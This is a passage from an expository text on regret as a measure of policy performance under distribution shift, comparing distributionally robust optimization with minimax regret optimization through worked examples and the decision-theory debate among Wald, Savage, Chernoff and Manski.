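$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t,a_t)-\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t,a).$$

The comparator is the one fixed action that would have done best over the whole sequence. The learner may change its action every round, and the total includes the losses it incurs while learning. Best-response regret instead evaluates one policy after training. *Dynamic regret* moves the minimum inside the sum, so the comparator can also change every round. Depending on the version, the comparator is the best action for that round's outcome or for that round's distribution.

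Suppose the rounds of the guessing example alternate between $P_1$ and $P_2$. Always guessing 0.6 has an average expected loss of 0.255. The best fixed guess, 0.3, has an average of 0.165, and making the best guess for each round's distribution has an average of 0.15. Always guessing 0.6 therefore has a cumulative regret of 0.09 per round and a dynamic regret of 0.105 per round. A learner that makes the best guess for each distribution has a cumulative regret of −0.015 per round, because it beats every fixed guess. Always guessing 0.3 has zero cumulative regret, but its expected loss in each round from $P_2$ is 0.03 higher than that of the best guess for $P_2$. Low cumulative regret therefore does not guarantee low regret on each distribution.

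### Regret on mixtures of distributions

The alternating rounds amount to a half-and-half mixture of $P_1$ and $P_2$. The policy 0.6 has a regret of 0.09 on that mixture, which is less than 0.105, the average of its regrets on $P_1$ and $P_2$. Because regret is convex in $P$, a policy's regret on a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of its regrets on the components.

Let $P_q=\sum_k q_kP_k$ be a mixture whose weights $q_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. For any fixed policy $g$, risk is linear in the weights: $R_{P_q}(g)=\sum_k q_kR_{P_k}(g)$. The best achievable risk is a minimum of such linear functions, so it is concave:

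$$R^*_{P_q}=\inf_{g\in F}\sum_k q_kR_{P_k}(g)\ \ge\ \sum_k q_k\inf_{g\in F}R_{P_k}(g)=\sum_k q_kR^*_{P_k}.$$

The inequality holds because the left side has to use one policy for all the components, while the right side can use a different one for each. Subtracting both sides from the risk of $f$, which is linear, gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_{P_q}(f)\ \le\ \sum_k q_k\,\mathrm{Regret}_{P_k}(f)\ \le\ \max_k\,\mathrm{Regret}_{P_k}(f).$$

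The highest regret over all mixtures equals the highest regret over the components, because each component is itself a mixture with all the weight on that component. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) proves this for squared error, and the same argument works for any loss and policy class as long as the risks are finite.

It is therefore enough to calculate five regrets for a family such as all mixtures of five hospitals. The result does not extend to a sixth hospital whose patients are not a mixture of the other five. It also helps less with families that have no short list of components. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) study one such family, all distributions within a certain distance of the training sample. They prove that calculating the highest ex-ante regret over this family is NP-hard even for some simple piecewise-linear loss functions,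 so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The highest absolute loss can be calculated efficiently for the same loss functions.

Convexity also means that pooled data can hide regret. Absolute loss, regret against a fixed baseline and ex-post regret are all linear in $P$, so their value on pooled data is the weighted average of their values on the parts. Best-response regret can be lower than that average. In the invented hospital, 10% of profile B patients have sepsis before the relation shift and 60% after it. If we pool equal numbers of patients from both periods, 35% of profile B patients have sepsis, so the best policy flags everyone. That policy has zero regret on the pooled data and after the shift, but a regret of 0.10 before the shift.

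This happens because the comparator on the pooled data also lacks the information to distinguish the two settings. If each patient's record included the hospital and period, and the class contained policies that used this information, flagging everyone would have a regret of 0.05 on the pooled data, the same as the average. Testing on each hospital separately avoids the problem.

### Estimating regret from a sample

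Suppose a hospital has a policy $f$ and $n$ labeled test cases from $P$ that were not used to choose $f$. The average loss of $f$ on these cases, $\hat R(f)$, is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$. $R^*_P$ is harder to estimate because nobody knows the best policy for $P$.

An obvious approach is to find the policy in $F$ with the lowest average loss on the test cases and subtract that loss. On average this overstates regret. The policy that does best on a sample is partly suited to the accidents of that sample, so its loss there is too low:

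$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{h\in F}\hat R(h)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{h\in F}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(h)\big]=R^*_P.$$

*Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (Lam and Qian, 2018) starts from this inequality to derive upper bounds on regret. The bias never grows as $n$ increases, but in the numerical tests of *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), it often shrank slowly and could still be significant in large samples. The estimate is useless if the class is very rich. For example, large enough decision trees could fit Taoyuan's 1,744 test patients almost perfectly, so the estimated regret of the sepsis model would be close to 0.60, its entire loss.

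Alternatively, one can compare $f$ with a reference policy $g$ from the same class, trained on separate target data, as in the previous section. On average, this comparison understates the regret of $f$ by the regret of $g$. Koh and colleagues trained their reference models with settings they had chosen for models facing a shift, and they note that this makes their gaps slightly too small.

Together, the two estimates bracket the true value:

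$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(f)-\hat R(g)\big]\ \le\ \mathrm{Regret}_P(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat R(f)-\min_{h\in F}\hat R(h)\Big].$$

Linear regression shows how wide the bracket can be. Suppose a linear model with 60 coefficients, the same number as in the exchange-rate forecast, is correct. Suppose also that the inputs are normally distributed, the noise has a variance of 1 and the true regret of $f$ is 0.30. With 600 test cases and another 600 for training $g$ by least squares, the lower estimate averages 0.19 and the upper one 0.40. With 6,000 of each, they average 0.29 and 0.31.

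The upward bias is also larger for smaller groups. In the same regression, subtracting the sample minimum overstates regret by 0.20 for a hospital with 300 test cases and by 0.01 for one with 6,000. A small hospital can therefore appear to have the worst regret only because it has few test cases.

The bracket holds on average, but in a single sample chance can push either estimate past the true value. For the upper limit, an older method of accounting for this splits the test cases into batches, finds the lowest loss in each and calculates a margin of error from the spread between batches. It needs roughly 30 batches, which would leave only 58 Taoyuan patients in each, and small batches make the bias worse. Lam and Qian instead draw many overlapping subsamples from the full test set and average their lowest losses. Their method gives a more precise estimate from the same data, but it has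 to solve the minimization problem many times.

That is practical for a regression or an ordering problem. For a large neural network it takes a lot of computation, and training may not find the lowest possible loss on the sample, which could make the upper limit too low. Comparison with a reference policy is more practical for such models because it doesn't need an exact minimum. Even so, researchers who train agents in simulated environments often don't have enough computing power to train a good reference policy for every environment, so they use estimates of regret that need less computation.

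## When the measures rank policies differently

On a single target distribution, regret and absolute loss always put policies in the same order. For any two policies $f$ and $g$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)-\mathrm{Regret}_P(g)=R_P(f)-R_P(g),$$

because the best achievable risk $R^*_P$ appears in both regrets and cancels. A hospital that only has to choose between two sepsis models for its own patients can compare their losses and never needs to estimate $R^*_P$.

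The same is true of an average over several targets with fixed weights $q_k$:

$$\sum_k q_k\,\mathrm{Regret}_{P_k}(f)=\sum_k q_kR_{P_k}(f)-\sum_k q_kR^*_{P_k}.$$

The last term does not contain $f$. Regret on the pooled data subtracts a different constant, $R^*_{P_q}$, but still ranks policies in the same order.

Performance drop subtracts $R_{P_0}(f)$, which does depend on the policy, so it can disagree with the other two measures even on one target. Suppose the best possible accuracy on the target is 82%:

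| Policy | Training accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 2 points |
| B | 75% | 72% | 3 points | 10 points |

B has the smaller drop, but A has higher target accuracy and lower regret, so A is the better choice for the target. The 82% figure affects the size of the regrets but not their order.

In general,

$$\mathrm{Drop}(f)-\mathrm{Drop}(g)=\big[R_P(f)-R_P(g)\big]-\big[R_{P_0}(f)-R_{P_0}(g)\big],$$

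so the better policy has the larger drop whenever its lead shrinks. Here, A's lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 8. If two policies have the same training risk, their drops differ by exactly as much as their target risks, and all three measures agree.

### Worst cases over a family

When there are several possible targets and nobody knows how to weight them, a common approach is to judge each policy by its worst result. Write

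$$V(f)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P(f),\qquad W(f)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)$$

for the worst-case risk and the worst-case regret. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) chooses the policy with the lowest $V$. *Minimax regret optimization* (MRO), as Agarwal and Zhang named it, chooses the policy with the lowest $W$. Call these policies $f_{\mathrm{DRO}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{MRO}}$, and assume for simplicity that all the minima and maxima exist.

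If the best achievable risk is the same number $c$ for every distribution in the family, then $W(f)=V(f)-c$, and DRO and MRO choose the same policy. They can disagree only if $R^*_P$ varies across the family, and the amount of variation limits how much the disagreement can cost. Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest values of $R^*_P$ in the family, and let $D=M-m$. Each regret is a risk minus a number between $m$ and $M$, so for every policy

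$$V(f)-M\ \le\ W(f)\ \le\ V(f)-m.$$

Applying the right-hand inequality to $f_{\mathrm{DRO}}$ and the left-hand one to $f_{\mathrm{MRO}}$ gives

$$W(f_{\mathrm{DRO}})\le V(f_{\mathrm{DRO}})-m\le V(f_{\mathrm{MRO}})-m\le W(f_{\mathrm{MRO}})+D.$$

The middle step holds because no policy has a lower worst-case risk than $f_{\mathrm{DRO}}$. Similarly,

$$V(f_{\mathrm{MRO}})\le W(f_{\mathrm{MRO}})+M\le W(f_{\mathrm{DRO}})+M\le V(f_{\mathrm{DRO}})+D.$$

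So the DRO policy's worst-case regret is at most $D$ above the minimum worst-case regret, and the MRO policy's worst-case risk is at most $D$ above the minimum worst-case risk. By the same inequalities, if the worst-case risks of two policies differ by more than $D$, the policy with the lower worst-case risk also has the lower worst-case regret.

There is also a bound without $D$, but it works in only one direction. As Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out, every policy satisfies

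$$V(f)-V(f_{\mathrm{DRO}})\ \le\ W(f).$$

To see why, take the distribution $P$ on which $f$ has its highest risk. That risk is $\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)+R^*_P$. The first term is at most $W(f)$, and the second is at most $V(f_{\mathrm{DRO}})$, because the DRO policy cannot have a risk below $R^*_P$ on $P$. A policy with a worst-case regret of 0.03 therefore has a worst-case risk within 0.03 of the lowest possible. The converse does not hold, because the DRO policy has the lowest possible worst-case risk but can have a worst-case regret almost $D$ above the minimum.

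DRO and MRO are two cases of a more general criterion. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, consider minimizing

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\,\big(R_P(f)-r_P\big),$$

where the $r_P$ are constants that someone has to choose. Equal constants give DRO, and $r_P=R^*_P$ gives MRO. Using the risk of a fixed baseline gives the criterion that Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied to exchange rates. The derivation above works for any two sets of constants if $D$ is the spread of the differences between them.

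The choice of constants can make a wide range of policies optimal under the criterion. Take a policy $g$ that has the lowest risk on some mixture of the distributions, and set each $r_P$ to $R_P(g)$. The criterion is then 0 for $g$. Any policy with a lower value would have lower risk than $g$ on every distribution, and therefore on the mixture, which contradicts the choice of $g$. Słowik and Bottou prove a version of this for local minima, which are the best one can hope to find when training neural networks. They regard choosing the constants as stating which performance differences between groups are acceptable.

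### A noisy distribution in the family

Agarwal and Zhang use the guessing task from the previous section to show that DRO and MRO can disagree. There, the number is always 0.1 under $P_1$ and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under $P_2$, and the loss is the squared error. The policy can only guess 0.3, which is better for $P_1$, or 0.6, which is better for $P_2$. Worst-case risk and worst-case regret put the two guesses in opposite orders:

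| Guess | Risk ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Worst-case risk | Regret ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04, 0.29 | 0.29 | 0, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21, 0 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 and MRO chooses 0.3. The spread $D$ is $0.26-0.04=0.22$. The DRO guess's worst-case regret is 0.18 above the lowest achievable, and the MRO guess's worst-case risk is 0.03 above the lowest achievable, so both are within the bound. The excess of 0.03 also equals the MRO guess's worst-case regret, which is the largest excess that Kurtz and van Parys's inequality allows.

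MRO's choice of 0.3 looks better here. The two distributions have means 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is 0.2 away from each, while 0.6 is 0.5 away from the first and 0.1 from the second. The guess 0.3 also has the lower average risk whenever $P_1$ gets more than one eighth of the weight.

The disagreement comes from the noise in $P_2$, which is easier to see if the policy may guess any number. If the means stay at 0.1 and 0.5 but the variance of $P_2$ is $v$ instead of 0.25, the risks of guessing $g$ are $(g-0.1)^2$ and $(g-0.5)^2+v$. MRO guesses 0.3, midway between the means, whatever $v$ is. For $v$ up to 0.16, DRO guesses $0.3+1.25v$, which makes the two risks equal. For larger $v$, it guesses 0.5, the best guess for $P_2$, and $P_1$ no longer affects the choice.

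One very difficult distribution can determine the DRO solution in this way in any family. Suppose $h$ is the best policy for a difficult distribution $H$, and its risk on every other distribution is at most $R^*_H$. Then $h$ is a DRO solution, whatever its regret on the other distributions, because every policy has a risk of at least $R^*_H$ on $H$. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose data come from bad cameras. DRO may then select a policy that does much worse on all the other groups for a small gain on the blurred images.

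### Noise in regression and data compression

For regression with squared error, Freni and colleagues show that noise has no effect on MRO if the class contains the true relation for every distribution. Let $f^*_P(x)$ be the mean outcome for input $x$ under $P$. The best achievable risk is then the noise variance, and subtracting it leaves

$$W(f)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(f^*_P(x)-f(x))^2\big].$$

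More noise at one hospital can change the DRO policy but not the MRO policy, which is the policy DRO would produce if no hospital had any noise. This holds when the distributions are known exactly. With a finite sample, noise also makes the estimates less precise.

Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, find a similar result for principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements by a few weighted combinations of them. Analysts can score a summary by the variance it retains or by the variance it loses. The two add up to the total variance, so they rank summaries the same way on a single dataset. Across several datasets, the summary with the best worst-case retained variance can differ from the one with the best worst-case lost variance. These two absolute scores disagree only because the total variance differs between datasets. Regret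 is the same for both scores, because subtracting the best achievable value on each dataset cancels the total variance.

One of their examples has two datasets and three uncorrelated measurements. The variances of the measurements are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first dataset and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The summary is a single combination of the measurements. If the first measurement has a squared weight of $a$ and the third has $1-a$, the summary retains a variance of $0.9a$ in the first dataset and $0.6(1-a)$ in the second. The total variance is 1 in both datasets, so the two absolute scores both lead to $a=0.4$, which retains 0.36 in each dataset. The best summary for each dataset alone would retain 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so the regrets at $a=0.4$ are 0.54 and 0.24. MRO gives $a=0.6$, which makes both regrets 0.36.

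Now suppose that noise with a variance of 0.2 affects every measurement in the first dataset. Whatever the weights, the summary retains 0.2 more variance there and loses 0.4 more. The best values of $a$ change as follows:

| Criterion | Best $a$ without noise | Best $a$ with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case retained variance | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Worst-case lost variance | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.60 | 0.60 |

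Using retained variance shifts the choice toward the other dataset, because the noisy one now appears to do well. Using lost variance shifts the choice toward the noisy dataset, which appears to do badly by that measure. Fries and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulations with finite samples.

Insensitivity to noise does not guarantee better results on new data. Freni and colleagues predicted house prices in 25 Californian counties, in five rounds. In each round, they held out five neighboring counties and trained on the other 20. One random forest (an average of many decision trees) minimized the highest squared error among the training counties, and another minimized the highest regret. They then compared the highest squared error on the held-out counties:

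| Held-out group | Trained for worst-case error | Trained for worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| II | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| III | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| IV | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| V | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The forest trained for worst-case error had the lower worst-case error in four of the five groups. The comparison favors that forest because it uses the criterion the forest was trained for, and the table does not show which forest had the lower regret. The forest trained for regret did better in group II, where prices were comparatively easy to predict. Freni and colleagues suggest that easy counties like these do not dominate the worst-case error. Some counties, such as Marin and San Francisco, were hard to predict whichever county supplied the training data, which suggests that the best achievable risk varies across the state.

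### A case where DRO chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where they consider DRO's choice arguably right. It has three policies and two distributions, with the risks below, where 0.01 replaces the small number $\varepsilon$ in the original.

| Policy | Risk ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Worst-case risk | Regret ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0.60 | 0.60 |
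| $f_2$ | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51, 0 | 0.51 |

DRO chooses $f_3$ and MRO chooses $f_2$. The risk of $f_3$ is 0.01 higher than that of $f_2$ under $P_1$ but 0.50 lower under $P_2$, so $f_3$ has the lower average risk unless $P_1$ gets more than 98% of the weight. MRO still chooses $f_2$ because the largest regret of $f_2$ is 0.01 lower than that of $f_3$.

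The spread $D$ is 0.40, and the MRO policy's worst-case risk is 0.39 above the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the excess approaches $D$, so the bound on the MRO policy's risk cannot be any lower in general. The bound on the DRO policy's regret is also tight. For example, if one policy has risks of 0 and 0.51 and a second has risks of 0.50 and 0.50, DRO chooses the second because its worst-case risk is 0.01 lower. But the second policy's worst-case regret is 0.50, while the first's is 0.01. Here $D$ is 0.50 and the excess regret is 0.49.

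MRO's choice of $f_2$ depends on $f_1$, which neither method would choose. Because $f_1$ has no loss under $P_1$, the other two policies' losses of about 0.5 there count as regret, even though avoiding them means accepting a loss of 1 under $P_2$. Without $f_1$ in the class, the best achievable risk under $P_1$ would be 0.50, and the worst-case regret would be 0.50 for $f_2$ and 0.01 for $f_3$. MRO would then choose $f_3$, as DRO does. Removing a policy that DRO would not have chosen does not change DRO's choice.

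Agarwal and Zhang expect such cases when the best policies for different distributions differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. If $f_1$ appears perfect only because it fits noise in a small sample from $P_1$, the estimated regret of the other policies is too high, and MRO compares them with a result that no policy can achieve on new data.

### Ordering newspapers under uncertain demand

Fiechtner and Blanchet compare ERM, DRO and MRO on the newsvendor problem from the previous section, in which a seller buys newspapers for 0.1 each and sells them for 2. The reference sample is 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The family contains every demand distribution within a type-2 Wasserstein distance of 10 from this sample. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into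 the other. Raising or lowering every demand in the sample by 10 newspapers therefore gives a distribution at the edge of the family.

| Method | Order | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| MRO | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

The profits are averages over demand, at the least and most favorable distributions in the family. The MRO order's worst-case profit is 1.02 lower than the DRO order's, and its worst-case regret is 5.72 lower. The spread $D$ is at least 38 in this family, because raising or lowering every demand by 10 raises or lowers the best achievable profit by 19. The bound of $D$ is therefore far too loose to be useful here. The one-sided bound is tighter, limiting the MRO order's shortfall in worst-case profit to 3.07.

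The MRO order is the largest because a missed sale costs the seller 1.90 in profit and an unsold newspaper costs only 0.10. A simplified family with only two distributions shows the effect. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is either 90 or 110:

| Method | Order | Profit if the mean is 90 | Profit if the mean is 110 | Regret (90, 110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 106.4 | 168.9 | 197.3 | 0, 9.6 |
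| ERM (mean of 100) | 116.4 | 168.3 | 205.2 | 0.6, 1.7 |
| MRO | 119.0 | 168.1 | 206.1 | 0.85, 0.85 |

Profit is always lowest when demand is low, so DRO chooses the best order for a mean of 90. That order earns only 0.8 more than the MRO order if demand is low, but 8.8 less if demand is high. The ERM order has a larger regret when demand is high than when it is low. Raising the order reduces the larger regret and increases the smaller one, so MRO raises it until the two are equal. The orders for the full family are different because it also allows changes in the shape of the demand distribution. There too, two distributions attain the highest regret at the MRO order, one with lower demand and one with higher demand.

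A different purchase price can reverse the direction in which the MRO order moves. When Fiechtner and Blanchet raised the price to 1.5, an unsold newspaper cost three times as much as a missed sale, and the MRO order fell below the ERM order as the family grew. At a price of 1, where the two mistakes cost the same, the MRO and ERM orders were indistinguishable. The DRO order shrinks as the family grows, whatever the price.

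At the original price, the MRO order has a lower worst-case profit than the ERM order (166.55 against 167.36), even though ERM ignores distribution shift. Kurtz and van Parys give another example, in which a company has to place a delivery hub before it knows where its customers will be. The cost is the average squared distance between hub and customers, which equals the squared distance from the hub to the customers' mean location plus the variance of their locations. The variance is the same for every hub, so regret depends only on the distance to the mean, and the MRO hub is at the center of all the mean locations that the family allows. Worst-case cost also depends on the variance, which is high when some customers are far away, and the MRO hub need not move toward those customers. In this example, the MRO hub had a higher worst-case cost than a hub at the forecast mean, however far the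 customers' distribution was allowed to depart from the forecast.

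## Whether the unavoidable loss should be subtracted

MRO differs from DRO only in that it subtracts the best achievable risk, $R^*_P$, before taking the maximum over the family. The argument for subtracting it runs as follows:

1. No policy in the class has a risk below $R^*_P$ on $P$.
2. A measure for choosing between policies should respond only to loss that the choice can change.
3. So the measure should subtract $R^*_P$.

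By definition, no policy in a given class with given inputs can beat $R^*_P$. But when one policy has to serve several distributions, $R^*_P$ leaves out part of the unavoidable loss. Suppose a policy for the invented hospital has to work both before and after the relation shift, without knowing which case applies. Leaving profile B patients unflagged gives a regret of 0 before the shift and 0.40 after it, while flagging them gives 0.10 before and 0 after. Flagging a random 80% of them gives a regret of 0.08 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible without knowing the distribution. A worst-case regret above zero is therefore not in itself a sign of a poor policy.

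A game in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) supports the premise that only avoidable loss should count. A player faces three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess which kind the odd coin is. A wrong guess costs 8, and inspecting one coin costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, whatever the guess.

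The player minimizes worst-case regret by inspecting a coin at random and guessing that the odd one is of the other kind. That guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected cost is $1+8/3\approx 3.67$ in every case. The tax and bonus cancel out of the regret. Minimizing worst-case loss leads to a different choice. The loss is highest when the odd coin is a penny, so the player should guess "penny" without looking, which gives a worst-case loss of 10 instead of 13.67. Without the tax and bonus, minimizing worst-case loss would also involve inspecting a coin. It seems wrong that a tax the player cannot influence should make the inspection worthless.

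The objection to this premise is that the people affected bear the whole loss. A patient with undetected sepsis is just as ill if no model could have detected it. This is a good reason to report absolute loss and to use it for decisions that can change $R^*_P$. For example, a health system deciding which hospital should get a new blood test needs to know how much the test would lower the risk at each one, and regret does not measure that.

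It is less clear that the objection gives a reason to choose a different *policy*. It does if the same reduction in loss matters more to people who are already badly off. Suppose one policy lowers the risk at a hard hospital from 0.60 to 0.55, and another lowers the risk at an easy hospital from 0.20 to 0.14. Someone who measures harm by the square of the risk would prefer the first policy, even though the second removes more loss. On this view, the unavoidable loss affects which policy is better, even though no policy can change it. But this view does not support DRO either, because DRO would let the risk at the easy hospital rise from 0.20 to 0.54 to get the same reduction at the hard hospital, which is worse overall by the squared measure.

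The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. They imply that adding a constant to every policy's loss on one distribution should not change which policy is chosen, a condition that TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls *bonus invariance*. MRO satisfies this condition, but so do an average with fixed weights and the highest loss relative to a fixed baseline policy. The argument therefore counts against DRO but doesn't favor MRO over these two alternatives.

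### Wald's rule and Savage's change to it

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the criterion behind DRO in the 1930s and 1940s, and set out the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). With rewards instead of losses, the criterion is called the *maximin* rule. In a passage quoted in Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Wald considered it reasonable when there is no known probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Savage recalls that Wald gave no other motivation for the rule, except that it might appeal to some people.

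In 1951, Savage proposed subtracting the best achievable result. He avoided the word "regret" because he found it too emotional. He at first thought the idea was Wald's, because in Wald's typical problems the right decision has zero loss in every state, so the subtraction makes no difference. Wald said he had not proposed it, but was tentatively sympathetic to it.

Savage's main reason for the change was that Wald's rule can ignore any amount of evidence. One of his examples comes from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A forecaster sees $n$ tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, $p$, is unknown, and then names a number $q$. The forecaster pays $(1-q)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $q^2$ if it is tails. The expected loss is

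$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term, $p(1-p)$, is the best achievable risk, which is highest for a fair coin, at 0.25. Always forecasting $q=0.5$ has an expected loss of 0.25 for every $p$, and no forecast does better when the coin is fair, so Wald's rule gives 0.5 even after 100 heads in 100 tosses. Subtracting $p(1-p)$ leaves only the squared error. The rule with the lowest worst-case regret then moves the observed share of heads slightly toward 0.5, and gives about 0.95 after the same 100 heads. Its regret is $1/\big(4(1+\sqrt n)^2\big)$ for every $p$, or about 0.002 for 100 tosses, while always forecasting 0.5 has a regret of up to 0.25.

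The same thing happens when the loss comes from injury rather than noise. Savage imagines a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it brings a loss of 1, using it brings a loss of 10 if it is defective, and using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected loss of 1.45, compared with 1 for replacing the ladder regardless, so under Wald's rule the ladder is replaced whatever the test shows. Following the test has a regret of at most 0.45, while replacing the ladder regardless has a regret of 2 if it is sound.

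Manski uses minimax regret to choose medical treatments. Suppose two treatments have unknown success rates, each anywhere between 0 and 1. In the worst case, neither treatment ever works, so every way of using the trial data has the same worst-case loss, and Wald's rule gives no reason to look at the data. The regret of a decision rule is the probability that it picks the worse treatment, multiplied by the difference in success rates. In a trial with 145 patients per treatment, picking whichever treatment did better has a worst-case regret of 0.01, the lowest possible. Picking the new treatment only if it is significantly better at the conventional 5% level has a worst-case regret of 0.05. The significance test does worse because it guards against only one of the two possible mistakes and ignores how much each would lower the success rate.

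These examples make a strong case against Wald's rule when data are available. They do not show that minimizing worst-case regret is right in general, and Savage did not think it was. In the coin-tossing problem, most statisticians would forecast the observed share of heads. With 100,000 tosses, this has higher regret than the minimax forecast only if $p$ is between about 0.46 and 0.54, and then by at most 0.6%. Anyone not already fairly sure that $p$ is in that range has reason to prefer the observed share.

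Savage also considered an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that ordinary car engines would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same worst-case regret, so the minimax regret rule recommends tossing a coin, although almost anyone would have refused. He regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb, most acceptable when the worst-case regret is small, as it often is when data are cheap to collect. By the second edition, he considered minimax rules to be among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

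### Adding a policy to the class

As the three-policy example in the previous section showed, MRO's choice between two policies can depend on a third that it does not choose. Herman Chernoff, another statistician, raised this in 1954, and it is the best-known objection to minimax regret. Suppose the options are policies A and B, and a third policy, C, then becomes available:

| Policy | Loss ($P_1$, $P_2$) | Worst-case loss | Regret without C | Regret with C |
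|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |
| C | 10, 0 | 10 | – | 10, 0 |

Without C, the lowest achievable loss under $P_2$ is 2, and A has the lower worst-case regret (3 against 4). Adding C reduces the lowest achievable loss under $P_2$ to 0, which raises A's worst-case regret to 5 and leaves B's at 4. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes from A to B, while minimizing worst-case loss gives B both times. Savage compares this change to a customer switching from chicken to duck after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

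Chernoff's condition is a version of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Part of it, as stated in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance*, is that if new options make someone drop an earlier choice, at least one of the new options must be among the new choices. Here the new choice is B, which was available all along. Letting MRO randomize reduces the switch but doesn't remove it. MRO then picks A with probability 4/7 when C is unavailable and 2/7 when C is available, and never picks C.

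For learned policies, the options are the policies in the class. A and B could be two linear models for use at two hospitals, and C a neural network that relies on a pattern found only at the second hospital. Adding the network to the class does not change the linear models' predictions, and A is still better at the first hospital and B at the second, but their order by worst-case regret reverses. The same can happen in a benchmark that reports worst-case regret when someone trains a better reference model for one of the test distributions.

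Enlarging the class lowers $R^*_P$ by some amount $\delta_P\ge 0$, which raises every policy's regret on $P$ by $\delta_P$. If $\delta_P$ is the same on all distributions, the order of the policies cannot change. Otherwise, two policies can switch order only if their worst-case regrets differed by no more than the gap between the largest and smallest $\delta_P$. In the example, $\delta_P$ is 0 under $P_1$ and 2 under $P_2$, so the gap is 2, which is larger than A's lead of 1.

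Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that people choose from the options they actually have, and that consistency across hypothetical sets of options is not a virtue in itself. Manski adds that Chernoff appealed to intuition without showing that the inconsistency makes anyone worse off. For Manski, everyone who lacks probabilities is bound only to avoid *dominated* options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Minimax regret meets this requirement whenever its solution is unique. Manski considers it one reasonable criterion among several, not the correct one.

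This reply is persuasive for a doctor choosing once between two treatments. It is weaker for machine learning, because researchers do enlarge policy classes and add reference models. The inconsistency can therefore occur in practice, as when someone picks policy A in March and policy B in April because of an added network that nobody intends to use.

Savage accepts that the inconsistency would be absurd in a rule meant to find the best option, but he does not claim that minimax regret does this. He also suggests reading it as a rule for groups. Each distribution is then one member's belief, and regret is how much that member thinks the group is giving up. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose is available. In the example, the member who believes in $P_2$ would give up 3 by accepting A when C is unavailable and 5 when it is available,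 so B becomes the better compromise. This reading makes sense when the distributions are hospitals or user groups with competing interests, but fits less well when they are guesses about a single future.

A more practical remedy is to fix the comparator in advance, separately from the class being searched. If $R^*_P$ always refers to the best of all possible policies with the given inputs, then adding a network to the class does not change any policy's regret. But the best possible policy is usually unknown, so its risk must be estimated, and every improved estimate can reorder the policies just as C did.

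### What the axioms settle

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), which appeared in revised form in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor compared decision criteria by the conditions they satisfy. Policies A and B are enough to show the pattern. The equal-weight average in the table treats $P_1$ and $P_2$ as equally likely:

| Criterion | Choice from A and B | After adding C | After adding 3 to every loss under $P_1$ | After listing $P_2$ twice |
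|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | B | B | A | B |
| Worst-case regret | A | B | A | A |
| Equal-weight average | A | A | A | B |

Each criterion changes its choice in exactly one column. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a criterion should have and notes that none of the common criteria has them all. An iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for problems that meet certain conditions.

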